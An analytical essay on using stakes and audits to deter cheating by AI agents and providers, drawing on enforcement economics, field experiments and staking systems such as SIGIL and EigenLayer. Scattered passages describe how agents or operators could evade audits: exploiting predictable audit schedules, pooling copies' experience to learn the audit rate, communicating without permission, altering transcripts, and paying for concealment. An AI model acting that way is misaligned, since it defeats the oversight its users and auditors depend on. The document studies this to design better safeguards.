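Their example has 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, everyone faces a 50 per cent chance of a check, none of the potential criminals is deterred, and the crime rate is one half. If the police instead check all the brown-eyed citizens, who make up half the population, no brown-eyed person offends and the crime rate falls to one quarter.

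The same thing can happen with a bond. Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 jobs, the stake is $100, the gain from defecting is $3, and auditors can check only 200 jobs. Spreading the audits evenly gives an expected penalty of $2, so every agent defects. If the marketplace announces that it will audit only providers whose account numbers end in 0 to 5, who do 6,000 of the jobs, their expected penalty rises to $3.33 and they stay honest. Defections fall from 10,000 to 4,000. With 400 audits, an even spread would deter everyone, and concentrating the audits would only leave some jobs unprotected.

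Concentrating audits helps here because auditing a group deters nobody in it until the expected penalty reaches $3. When gains from defecting vary so widely that each extra audit deters about as many agents as the last, moving audits between groups doesn't improve deterrence. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applied similar reasoning to schools. Pupils who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives, so teachers should tell them exactly what a test will cover. Otherwise the chance that any one topic comes up may be too small to make studying it worthwhile.

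Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced some of their radar checks in advance between 2000 and 2003, rotating them among stretches of road. Eeckhout and colleagues treated these as crackdowns and used data on 6.5 million cars to compare speeding on stretches with and without announced checks. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement would be close to its cost.

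Crackdowns work only if people believe the announcement and cannot move to the unchecked group. An operator with two accounts could break the second condition by sending its honest work through the audited account and cheating through the other.

### Drivers and fish sellers who learned the pattern

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes a field experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where drivers could change roads to avoid them. Some police stations always put their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, while others rotated it at random among three roads. The trial covered 183 stations, of which 123 ran checkpoints, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the trial.

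Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17 per cent and deaths at night by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. After the first two weeks, police at the fixed checkpoints caught slightly fewer drunk drivers than those at the rotating ones, even though they were on the most promising road. They caught fewer as the number of past checks rose, which suggests that drivers had learned to take another route.

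Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, found the same advantage for unpredictable checks in Chile, where selling hake is illegal in September. Inspectors could fine a seller $200, about two weeks' earnings, and confiscate the fish. Groups of sellers rotate among street markets on set days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned some groups to be inspected on a regular schedule and others on varying days, and sent mystery shoppers to ask for hake.

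| Type of inspection | Change in stalls selling hake, relative to no inspections |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 percentage points |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 percentage points |
| More than one visit a week | −7.0 percentage points |
| One visit a week | −16.2 percentage points |

The effect of predictable visits was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance only about 4 times in 100. Sellers on a predictable schedule tended to sell hake at the markets where they had not met an inspector, but this pattern is weaker evidence because the inspectors chose which markets to visit.

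More frequent visits seemed to work less well, perhaps because sellers learned from each visit what inspectors overlooked, such as fish in a cooler behind the stall. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that extra inspections backfire.

These results are compatible with the theory of crackdowns. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, targeting one market is better in the long run when there are too few inspectors to deter sales in two. When there are enough, spreading visits evenly is better. But a predictable pattern always fails to deter cheating in the cases it leaves unchecked, and an AI provider can exploit such a pattern more easily than a driver can. If auditors always re-ran the first request of each hour, software could send that request to the advertised model and all the others to a cheaper one. Auditing only jobs above a certain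 price would give agents a reason to stay just below it.

### Keeping the rate secret

A service that picks jobs to audit at random must still decide whether to publish the audit rate. Secrecy helps when the true rate is too low to deter agents and some of them overestimate it. Suppose the service audits 1 per cent of jobs, the gain from defecting is $3, and the stake is $200, so an agent stays honest only if it expects a rate above 1.5 per cent. If half of the agents believe the rate is 2 per cent and half believe it is 0.5 per cent, secrecy deters half of them and an announcement would deter none. With a $400 stake, the threshold falls to 0.75 per cent, so an announcement deters all of them, while secrecy still deters only half. Agents may also react to the uncertainty itself, but experimental results conflict on whether it makes them more or less likely to defect.

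Some criminologists recommend exploiting such overestimates. Eeckhout and colleagues cite Lawrence Sherman's advice that police should publicise a crackdown heavily and then secretly scale it back, although Sherman warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. The Rajasthan experiment gives the idea some support. Rotating checkpoints continued to reduce accidents for at least 90 days after they ended, probably because drivers could not easily tell that the police had stopped.

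An announcement works only if people believe it. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the Rajasthan data and simulated a campaign that the police announced in advance. The announcement had a moderate effect given what drivers believed at the time, but it would have stopped drunk driving completely if regular campaigns had already given drivers accurate expectations.

Audit rates are hard to keep secret for long because offenders compare experiences. In Chile, about 4 per cent of sellers in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one were hiding hake or claiming it had been frozen before the ban, compared with none in markets further away. Word of the inspections had apparently spread within a month.

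Copies of one AI agent could learn the audit rate much faster than a single agent, which learns little from ten unpunished defections. If a thousand copies each defect once and ten lose their stakes, their operator can estimate that the rate is between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. With stakes of $200, this test would cost $2,000 in forfeitures and bring in $3,000, so the operator would profit from finding out that the stakes were too small. With stakes of $400, the operator would lose $1,000 on average and learn that defection does not pay. Secrecy is therefore fragile when the stakes are too small to deter defection, which is when the service needs it.

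An operator can pool this experience from its own records. Agents with different operators would need to communicate, and some agents already do so without permission. Agents shared a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports the discovery of another used by OpenAI's agents. Neither case involved bonds, but agents could share information about audits in the same way.

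### Hiding which jobs face an audit

Keeping secret which jobs will be checked does not depend on anyone holding a mistaken belief, because an agent that knows the exact audit rate still cannot tell whether the service will check its current job. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a related situation, in which a developer tests an AI agent that cannot distinguish a test from real use. An agent with bad aims then has a reason to act on them even during a test, since the use might be real, so it may reveal itself before the developer deploys it.

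Audits have to remain unpredictable after a provider has been audited, as well as before. If a service audits each provider once, at random, in every block of 100 jobs, a provider that has just been audited knows that the remaining jobs in the block, about half on average, won't be. Auditing each job independently with a 1 per cent probability requires the same number of audits on average, and the provider never knows that a job is safe from audit.

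The draw should also come after the provider has delivered its work, as with Lim and Yong's samples. The service can then publish the draw and the audit results, so that customers and providers can count the audits and check whether the service kept to its announced rate.

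## When agents spend to avoid detection

An agent can lower the detection probability *p* by using money, computing power or effort to hide its defection. A larger stake gives it more reason to do so. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) illustrates this with a $100,000 fine. A risk-neutral offender would pay up to $1,000 to reduce the chance of the fine by one percentage point, and up to $2,000 if the fine doubled.

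Most enforcement theory leaves out spending to avoid detection. Polinsky and Shavell's survey, for example, treats the probability of detection as determined by what the authorities spend on finding and prosecuting offenders.

### The smallest stake when concealment is for sale

A simple model shows how much concealment can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real market. An agent that defects can spend *x* dollars on concealment, which lowers the detection probability from its starting value *p*₀ to

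*p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*x*/*k*).

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*, the price of concealment, is the amount an agent must spend to cut *p* to about 37 per cent of its previous value. Halving *p* costs about 0.693*k*, so if *k* is $1,000, each successive halving costs about $693.

Defecting costs the agent its expected penalty plus its spending on concealment, or *p*₀*Se*^(−*x*/*k*) + *x*. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, also assume that offenders minimise this sum. Setting its derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

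*x* = *k* ln(*p*₀*S*/*k*).

If *p*₀*S* is below *k*, concealment costs more than it saves, and the simple rule *g*/*p*₀ still holds. Otherwise the agent keeps spending until its expected penalty has fallen to *k*, and its total cost is *k* + *k* ln(*p*₀*S*/*k*). Defection is unprofitable when this total exceeds the gain. For gains above *k*, the stake must therefore satisfy

*S* > (*k*/*p*₀)*e*^(*g*/*k* − 1).

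The simple rule grows in proportion to the gain, but this one grows exponentially. With a *p*₀ of 0.5 and a *k* of $1,000, the two rules give these stakes:

| Gain from defecting | Simple rule | With concealment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $4,000 | $5,400 |
| $3,000 | $6,000 | $14,800 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $109,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $16.2 million |

If the gain from defecting is $5,000 and the stake is $10,000, the agent spends $1,609 on concealment, which lowers *p* from 50 to 10 per cent. Its expected penalty is then $1,000, leaving a profit of $2,391. Doubling the stake adds only $693 to the cost of defecting, because the agent can halve *p* again for that amount. Defection stops being profitable when the stake reaches $109,000, where the agent would have to spend $4,000 to lower *p* to 0.9 per cent.

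A detection rate measured at one stake is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another. If the service planted violations without hiding them, it would measure a detection rate of 50 per cent and ask for $10,000 in collateral. If it somehow learned that it was catching only 10 per cent of real cheats at that stake, it would ask for $50,000. Agents would respond by spending $3,219 on concealment, which would lower *p* to 2 per cent, and would still make a profit of $781 by defecting. Dividing the gain by the new rate would give $250,000, more than twice the collateral needed, because the calculation leaves out what agents now spend on hiding.

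The result depends heavily on how quickly the cost of concealment rises. If the first halving of *p* cost $1,000 and each later halving cost twice as much as the one before, a stake of $18,000 would deter the $5,000 defection.

### Why a capable agent may pay less

The required stake rises steeply as *k* falls. For the $5,000 gain, it is about $17,900 if *k* is $2,000 and about $8.1 million if *k* is $500. Concealment may cost a more capable agent less because it needs less time to work out what auditors look for and to make its work appear honest. The altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found suggest that some agents can already interfere with the records that auditors use, but they don't show how much concealment costs those agents. Auditors can also use better models, which may raise *p*₀ or *k*, so the agent's ability relative to the auditor's matters more than its ability alone.

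Software can also reuse a method of concealment. If a method works on 100 jobs, each with its own stake, its cost per job is a hundredth as large, which has the same effect as dividing *k* by 100. At a *k* of $1,000, a defection worth $50 would ordinarily be too small to justify any concealment, and a stake of $100 would deter it. With the cost spread over 100 jobs, *k* is effectively $10, and each stake has to be about $1,090.

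### Malik's case against the maximum fine

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the best fine may be below the maximum when offenders can pay to lower their chance of being caught. Large fines, which Becker had assumed were nearly costless, lead offenders to spend money on avoidance that benefits no one.

In the model above, raising the stake from $10,000 to $100,000 deters agents whose gains are between $2,609 and $4,912. Agents with larger gains still defect, but each spends another $2,303 on concealment. Their expected penalty stays at $1,000, so the service collects no more from them on average. If most of the remaining defectors have large gains, the increase may waste more than it saves, even before counting the capital that honest agents must lock up.

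Malik also considered screening offenders by how much they gain. As Sanchirico explains, a court that could observe everyone's gain would impose the maximum fine when the gain was smaller than the harm, and no fine otherwise. The fine would deter everyone who faced it, so the only people who offended would be those with no reason to hide it. But offenders would then have a reason to hide information about their gains.

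The argument for setting penalties below the maximum applies more to fines and bonds than to prison. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, found that if imprisonment is the only punishment, it should still be as severe as possible. Imprisonment is expensive, so avoidance that keeps people out of prison has some social benefit.

### When a larger penalty increases offending

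Nussim and Tabbach (2009) found in *Deterrence and avoidance* that heavier punishment or more enforcement can increase crime. This cannot happen in the model above, where the agent defects either once or not at all. A larger stake always makes that defection less profitable, however well the agent adjusts its concealment.

This can happen when an agent chooses how often to defect and the same concealment hides every defection. Suppose an agent has 100 jobs. It would gain $10 from defecting on each of 20 jobs and $3 on each of the other 80. The service detects 10 per cent of defections and takes a fixed sum from the stake for each one it detects. For $320, the agent can lower the detection rate to 1 per cent on all its jobs.

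| Forfeiture per detected defection | Profit without concealment | Profit with concealment | Defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | $70 | 20 |
| $90 | $20 | $30 | 100 |
| $130 | $0 | −$10 | 0 |

With a $50 penalty, the agent does not pay for concealment and defects only on the 20 most profitable jobs. At $90, concealment becomes worthwhile, and once the agent has paid for it, defecting on the other 80 jobs is profitable too. A penalty above $120 deters all 100 defections. Raising the penalty in small steps could therefore increase defections fivefold before stopping them.

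Economists call two activities complements if doing more of one makes the other more attractive, as is the case with concealment and defection here. If concealment instead used up computing power that the agent needed for defecting, the two would be substitutes, and a larger penalty that led to more concealment would also reduce defections. The finding that punishment can increase crime therefore depends on the two being complements. Malik's argument about waste applies in either case, because concealment still uses up resources. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim (2011) regard crime and avoidance as generally complements.

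A larger penalty can also increase defection if auditors respond by investigating less. In Friehe and Miceli's model, the enforcement authority and offenders choose their effort at the same time. If concealment makes each hour of investigation less productive, a higher penalty may lead the authority to investigate less. Crime can rise with the penalty in this model only if enforcement effort falls.

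Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) apply the idea to cartels in *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge*. Under a leniency programme, a cartel must stay valuable enough that no member prefers to confess. A higher fine lowers that value, so the members spend more on secrecy. This makes detection less likely, which lets them profitably raise prices further. The effect is weaker if firms keep their gains after detection, and it disappears if the authorities make the fine rise more steeply with the overcharge without raising its general level. A bond with forfeitures graduated by the severity of the defection could have the same advantage.

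### How much offenders spend

There are few systematic figures on the cost of avoidance, but Sanchirico collected indirect evidence from American regulation. When the Supreme Court heard a case about Arthur Andersen's destruction of Enron documents, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that deflecting government investigations was part of a lawyer's normal work. The association had 12,500 members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had been investigating Enron, had about 4,000 full-time posts, 1,000 of them in enforcement. Sanchirico admits that the comparison is imprecise, because many of those lawyers would have been defending clients against other authorities and some of the clients were innocent.

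Destroying documents routinely also takes staff. In 2000 Andersen saved money by dismissing some of its shredding staff, and by June 2001 its Enron accountants were surrounded by papers that company policy required them to destroy. According to the government, Andersen deleted electronic files at at least three times its usual rate after it learned of the SEC's inquiry. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty.

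Avoiding records altogether also wastes resources, though less visibly, because people forget what they agreed, misunderstand one another and have to redo work. These examples make it plausible that avoidance uses substantial resources, but they do not provide a value for *k*, which would require knowing how much each dollar spent on avoidance reduced the chance of detection.

### Penalties for concealment

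A service could take more of the stake when it finds that an agent tried to hide a defection. Stanley (1995) suggested that the law might add a general penalty for any concealment the authorities can prove. Sanchirico objects that such a penalty also gives offenders a reason to hide the concealment.

In Sanchirico's example, the law sets the same fine for covering up an offence and for covering up that cover-up, and raises it from $400,000 to $1 million. Each percentage point in the chance of a fine then adds $10,000 to the offender's expected fines, instead of $4,000. Suppose spending another $1,000 on the second cover-up lowers the chance of a fine for the first by two percentage points and raises the chance of a fine for the second by one. The higher fine adds $12,000 to the expected benefit of that spending and only $6,000 to its expected cost, so it encourages the second cover-up.

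To prevent this, the fine would have to rise with each layer of concealment, and investigators would have to tell the layers apart. Under the US federal sentencing guidelines that Sanchirico examined, the added penalty instead shrank with each layer. Obstructing justice typically added 18 months in prison, obstructing the resulting investigation added six months, and further layers added nothing. Shang and colleagues' proposal to audit operators more often after suspicious behaviour has a similar weakness, because it gives operators more reason to hide such behaviour.

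Some kinds of avoidance also cannot be penalized. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the examples of not creating incriminating evidence and fighting hard in court, and finds that deterring other kinds does not necessarily reduce total avoidance.

Even if penalties for concealment stopped all concealment, they could not deter defection when the stake is below *g*/*p*₀, because an agent could still defect openly and accept an expected penalty of *p*₀*S*. In the example with a $5,000 gain, these penalties could at best bring the required stake back down to $10,000.

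Tabbach and Nussim conclude that punishing avoidance may increase both avoidance and crime, whereas taxing or restricting it beforehand reduces both. They suggest making lawyers and accountants liable for helping offenders hide, which would raise the price of that help. A service for AI agents could restrict access to its records instead of waiting to punish agents that alter them.

Another option is to reward confession. Sanchirico discusses a proposal by Robert Innes to let offenders who report themselves pay slightly less than they would expect to lose by hiding. With a $10,000 stake, an agent in the model expects to lose $2,609 if it hides, so it would accept a forfeiture of $2,600 and spend nothing on concealment. Deterrence would be almost unchanged. But a service would not know each agent's price of concealment, and agents might confess to small defections to distract from large ones.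 Companies that reported themselves to the US Environmental Protection Agency disclosed mostly minor violations.

### Changing the checks or reducing the gain

Sanchirico prefers to make avoidance less effective. Suppose an offender facing a $1 million fine can spend $11,000 to lower the chance of detection by ten percentage points, which saves $100,000 in expected fines. If investigators change their methods so that the same spending lowers the chance by only one point, it saves $10,000, which is less than it costs. This approach adds no penalty for concealment, so it gives the offender no new reason to hide the concealment.

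Agents may spend more on concealment when it becomes more expensive. With a $10,000 stake, raising *k* from $1,000 to $1,500 increases an agent's spending on concealment from $1,609 to $1,806. Deterrence still improves, because the total cost of defecting rises from $2,609 to $3,306.

For the $5,000 gain, the remedies compare as follows:

| Change | Smallest deterrent stake |
|---|---|
| None | $109,000 |
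| Add re-runs of 5% of jobs that effort cannot influence | $28,100 |
| Double the price of concealment | $17,900 |
| Halve the gain | $9,000 |

The second row assumes that every false result the re-runs find leads to forfeiture. If a re-run costs $50, these audits add $2.50 to the average cost of a job. At the 8 per cent capital cost used earlier, the smaller stake saves about $124 on a job that lasts a week. Re-running 5 per cent of jobs would, on its own, require a stake of $100,000, slightly less than the $109,000 required with a test that initially detects half of defections but that agents can pay to evade.

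EigenAI's byte-for-byte comparison comes close to a check of this kind, although an operator might still influence whether anyone files a challenge. Some of Sanchirico's suggestions may work less well on AI agents. For example, questioning witnesses without their notes makes it harder for people to keep a false story consistent, but an agent may not have the same memory limits.

Reducing the gain is so effective in the model because the stake grows exponentially with it. A service could give an agent smaller jobs, although splitting one job into two helps only if the agent has to pay for concealment separately on each. It could also make honest work more rewarding, since Nussim and Tabbach find that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance. In the example with 100 jobs, suppose that defecting meant giving up honest work worth another $3 per job. The $10 gain would fall to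 $7, and the $3 gain would fall to zero. At a forfeiture of $90, the agent would then neither pay for concealment nor defect on any job.

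## Wrongful forfeiture as a limit on the stake

Auditors' mistakes limit the stake that honest agents will accept, even though a service needs a larger stake when agents can conceal defection. An honest agent risks wrongly losing its stake on every deal, so its expected loss rises with the stake until honest work is no longer profitable.

### The range of workable stakes

Let *v* be an honest agent's profit on a deal, before any forfeiture but after the cost of capital. With a false-positive rate of *q* per deal, the agent earns *v* − *qS* on average, and a defecting agent earns *v* + *g* − *pS*. Honesty pays at least as well when

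*S* ≥ *g*/(*p* − *q*).

Honest agents avoid losing money on average only if

*S* ≤ *v*/*q*.

A stake can meet both conditions only if

*p*/*q* ≥ 1 + *g*/*v*.

If the gain from defecting is $1,000, honest profit is $5 and *q* is 0.1 per cent, the detection probability has to be at least 201 times *q*, or 20.1 per cent.

| Detection probability | Minimum stake | Average wrongful loss per deal | Honest profit left |
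|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,004 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.201 | $5,000 | $5.00 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $10,101 | $10.10 | −$5.10 |
| 0.05 | $20,408 | $20.41 | −$15.41 |

Honest agents will accept a stake of at most $5,000 in every row. If the service requires $5,000 when the detection probability is 0.05, an honest agent breaks even and a defecting agent makes $755 a deal. If it requires the $20,408 needed to deter defection, honest agents leave.

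Even when *q* is only 0.1 per cent, the risk accumulates over repeated deals. The chance of at least one wrongful loss in *n* deals is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is 9.5 per cent after 100 deals, 50 per cent after 693 and 92 per cent after 2,500. An honest agent with a $2,004 stake needs 401 deals to earn enough to replace it, and has a one-in-three chance of losing the stake before then.

### Why more audits do not help

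Both *p* and *q* depend on how often auditors check. Suppose they audit a share *a* of deals, and forfeiture follows in a share *d* of audited defections and a share *m* of audited honest deals. Then *p* = *ad* and *q* = *am*, so *p*/*q* = *d*/*m* at any audit rate. Doubling the number of audits halves the minimum stake but doubles how often honest agents lose their stake.

Mistakes therefore do not by themselves undermine the case for large stakes and rare checks, as long as agents are risk-neutral. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion about fines. Mistakes become a problem when *d* falls and *m* does not, for example because agents have learned to hide their defections from a test that still wrongly flags honest work as often as before.

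Polinsky and Shavell credit Ivan Png with first emphasising, in 1986, that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. For a risk-neutral agent, deterrence depends on *d* − *m*, so equal increases in either kind of error weaken it equally. If auditors check every deal, *d* is 50 per cent and *m* is 0.1 per cent, the minimum stake in the example is $2,004. Raising *d* to 50.1 per cent or reducing *m* to zero would lower the stake to $2,000, but only reducing *m* to zero would also spare honest agents an average loss of $2 a deal.

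Png's analysis suggests a larger penalty to restore deterrence and a subsidy to bring participants back. In the last row of the table, a payment of $15.41 per deal would let honest agents break even. Defecting agents would receive it too, so it would not change the comparison between honesty and defection. If all agents were honest, wrongful forfeitures would bring in an average of $20.41 per deal, more than enough to fund the subsidy if the service kept the money instead of destroying it or paying it to challengers. Each agent would still face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing more than $20,000 on a $5 job.

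Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that the two errors are no longer equally harmful to deterrence when people are risk-averse. A risk-averse agent minds a wrongful forfeiture more than one that follows a defection, because an honest agent has no gain from defecting to offset the loss.

*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) separates mistakes about what someone did from mistakes about who did it. A person who commits a crime can still go to prison for somebody else's, so the risk of mistaken identity does not reduce the incentive to be honest. If wrongful forfeitures happened only because the service confused one agent with another, the minimum stake would return to about *g*/*p*. Honest agents would still lose *qS* on average, so the upper limit of *v*/*q* would remain.

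### What accuracy is worth

*Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines why reducing such errors is valuable and how errors affect the best penalty and probability of detection. With a bond, much of that value goes to honest agents. At a detection probability of 0.05, reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent lowers the minimum stake by only $368, but it cuts the average wrongful loss from $20.41 to $2.00, so honest agents can make a profit again.

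A second check on every finding of defection could cheaply reduce wrongful forfeitures. If the first audit wrongly accuses the agent in one of every thousand honest deals, a $500 review of each accusation adds only 50 cents to the average cost of an honest deal. The review must also confirm nearly all genuine defections, or *p* will fall too.

The accuracy a service needs depends on how the gain from cheating compares with honest profit, and a $1,000 temptation on a $5 job is an extreme case. In the model-substitution example, suppose a provider's honest profit is 10 per cent of its fees and a full substitution would save 25 per cent. Substituting on a tenth of requests then gains 2.5 per cent of fees, a quarter of honest profit, so *p*/*q* needs to be only 1.25. Even a fairly inaccurate test could therefore support a bond. For the test in *API-TAIL*, dividing the lowest detection rate in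 the main settings by the highest false-positive rate gives 4.8. A bond would not work for the older release that the test failed to distinguish, because no stake makes up for a test that flags honest and dishonest providers equally often.

### Stricter standards of proof

Instead of buying better evidence, a service can demand stronger evidence before it takes a stake. This lowers both *q* and *p*. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) models a court that penalises people only when the evidence against them exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes the weakest cases first, and a relatively large share of these involve innocent people. Under the paper's assumptions, combining a higher threshold with a larger penalty can keep deterrence constant while doing less harm to innocent people.

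The next table illustrates this with an invented test. Honest deals score 0 on average and defections score 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Auditors check every deal, the gain from defecting is $1,000, and capital costs 8 per cent a year.

| Score needed for forfeiture | Defections penalised | Honest deals penalised | Minimum stake | Average wrongful loss | Capital cost for one day |
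|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | $1,222 | $27.79 | $0.27 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | $2,005 | $2.71 | $0.44 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.003% | $6,304 | $0.20 | $1.38 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.00003% | $43,956 | $0.01 | $9.63 |

Kaplow assumes that raising a penalty costs nothing, so the court can keep tightening the standard until the penalty reaches the most people can pay. Capital costs limit the size of a bond well before that point. Of the four thresholds in the table, a score of 4 costs honest agents the least, at $1.58 a deal.

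Shavell found that when the same checks detect many kinds of offence, minor offences should carry low penalties. But Kaplow finds that if the authorities can also adjust the standard of proof, it is better to combine the maximum penalty with a stricter standard, even for minor offences. He adds that a stricter standard can increase the number of wrongful penalties, because people return to legitimate activities they had avoided for fear of being penalised by mistake.

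A service would struggle to confirm the lowest error rates in the table. It takes about 3,000 honest test runs without a false finding to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, and about 95,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.003 per cent. EigenAI's 10,000 runs on identical chips all matched, but the error rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. A verifier using the wrong type of chip is probably a bigger danger than a random discrepancy between identical machines.

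*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off. Its system, SIGIL, screens "skills", packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents. A committee of six automated methods voted on 779 malicious and 300 benign skills, accepting a skill if at least four methods judged it safe. Shen and colleagues then removed each method in turn and required three safe votes from the remaining five.

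| Committee | Malicious skills rejected | Benign skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All six methods | 98.5% | 4.5% |
| Without the static scan | 93.9% | 0.1% |

SIGIL does not take a stake from developers whose skills the committee rejects. If every rejection led to forfeiture of a stake, the minimum stake would be almost the same for both committees, at 1.06 and 1.07 times the gain. The smaller committee would cut honest developers' average wrongful loss from 4.8 to 0.1 per cent of the gain, but it would let through four times as many malicious skills. The 0.1 per cent is uncertain because it is based on only 300 benign skills. Even no mistakes on 300 skills would be compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent.

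### Penalties for fallible auditors

Auditors can make honest mistakes too. In SIGIL, auditors put up a stake, earn a reward when their vote matches the committee's verdict and pay a penalty when it does not. The slash coefficient is the ratio of that penalty to the standard reward. Shen and colleagues simulated 600 rounds in which auditors of varying accuracy each started with 200 credits.

With a coefficient of 1.5, auditors who were right only 65 per cent of the time could make money. At 2, auditors who were right 65 to 70 per cent of the time lost money, but more accurate ones could profit. At 4, an auditor who was right 80 per cent of the time lost 64.71 credits, nearly a third of its starting balance. Shen and colleagues recommend a coefficient between 2 and 3, partly because heavier penalties could lead honest auditors to avoid difficult cases.

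An auditor with 80 per cent accuracy earns four rewards for each penalty, so at full rewards it would break even with a coefficient of 4. It loses money in the simulation because rewards depend on reputation, which starts at a tenth of the maximum, while penalties apply in full from the first vote. New auditors therefore bear the greatest risk. A service could reduce that risk by starting with small penalties and raising them as an auditor's rewards grow, but dishonest newcomers would then have less to lose.

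### Accidents and buffers

Some forfeitures result from accidents. Ethereum takes stake from validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, if they sign conflicting messages. An operator can cause this by starting a backup machine with the same signing key while the original is still running. The signatures are genuine, so checking them more carefully would not show whether the operator intended to cheat.

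Software faults can also affect many agents at once. If 1,000 copies of an agent each have a $2,004 stake and their accidents are independent, their operator loses an average of one stake per 1,000 deals. If one faulty update triggers forfeiture for every copy, the operator loses about $2 million in a day. The average loss per deal could be the same in both cases, but the operator would need far larger reserves to survive the second.

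An accidental loss can also leave too little stake to deter deliberate cheating. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, study this for stakes that back several services, as in EigenLayer. In one example, three validators each have one unit of stake. Each pair of validators backs a different service, and corrupting any service earns one unit. Attacking all three services would cost three units and earn three, for no profit. If one validator disappears, the remaining two can attack all three services, losing two units and earning three. The attack becomes profitable even though each service originally had twice as much stake behind it as an attacker could gain from it.

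The remedy is a buffer across the whole network. If the stake needed for any attack exceeds the profit by at least a fraction *γ*, and an accident destroys a fraction *ψ* of all stake, the total loss after any resulting attacks is at most

(1 + 1/*γ*)*ψ*.

With a 10 per cent buffer, an accident that destroys 0.1 per cent of the stake can cause a total loss of at most 1.1 per cent. A 50 per cent buffer lowers this limit to 0.3 per cent, and a 1 per cent buffer raises it to 10.1 per cent. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that no tighter general limit is possible. They assume that the profit from each attack is known, but a real service would have to estimate it.

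For a single agent's bond, the upper limit of *v*/*q* restricts how much buffer the service can add to the minimum stake. At a detection probability of 0.5 in the original example, the stake could be anywhere from $2,004 to $5,000, so the service could double the minimum. At 0.21, the minimum is $4,785, and a buffer of more than 4.5 per cent would drive honest agents away.

### Partial forfeiture

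Taking only part of the stake lets an honest agent continue after a mistake, but it does not reduce the average wrongful loss if deterrence has to stay the same. If the service takes a fifth of the stake, the minimum stake in the example rises from $2,004 to $10,020, so a mistake still costs the agent $2,004.

Forfeiting the stake only after a second finding protects honest agents better. Over 100 deals with a *q* of 0.1 per cent, an honest agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of two or more wrongful findings. An agent that defects on every deal, with a 5 per cent chance of detection per deal, has a 96 per cent chance of two or more findings. However, it can defect until the first finding and then stop, collecting about 20 gains on average with almost no risk to its stake. Keeping the first finding secret would make this harder, but an agent that defected only once or twice would still be fairly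 safe.

### Appeals

Appeals lower *q* by returning stakes to honest agents, but they also lower *p* when they return stakes to cheats. Suppose appeals reverse 80 per cent of wrongful forfeitures and 5 per cent of correct ones. In the example with a detection probability of 0.05, *p* falls to 4.75 per cent and *q* to 0.02 per cent. The minimum stake rises to about $21,100, but the average wrongful loss drops from $20.41 to $4.23. Honest agents therefore keep, on average, 77 cents of their $5 profit, less the cost of appealing and of waiting for a decision.

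Agents that cheated will also appeal if appeals are free. A $1,200 deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would make appealing unprofitable for a cheat with a 5 per cent chance of winning. The deposit would add an average of 24 cents per deal to honest agents' costs, although some might not have $1,200 left after losing their stake.

Returning the stake after a successful appeal does not make up for the wrongful forfeitures that appeals fail to correct. *Reducing False Guilty Pleas and Wrongful Convictions through Exoneree Compensation* proposes large payments to people who are exonerated, because these payments lower the expected loss from a wrongful verdict. In the bond example, returning the stake plus 25 per cent after a successful appeal would reduce the average wrongful loss to zero. Some cheats would also collect the payment, but that would raise the minimum stake by less than 1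 per cent. A larger payment would give agents a reason to provoke false accusations against themselves.

SIGIL only partly compensates some wrongly penalised auditors. An auditor who correctly votes against a malicious skill pays a penalty if the majority approves it. If a later review reverses the decision, the approving auditors pay penalties, and the dissenters share 40 per cent of those penalties. With three approving auditors and two dissenters, each dissenter recovers some reputation but only 60 per cent of its original penalty. The delay and the shortfall give honest auditors a reason to vote with the expected majority.

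### Forfeiture only on self-proving evidence

A service can avoid most disputes by taking a stake only when the evidence proves the offence without anyone having to judge it. Cochinescu's supply-chain system, which automatically penalises only companies that contradict themselves, produced no false accusations in a test on a single machine.

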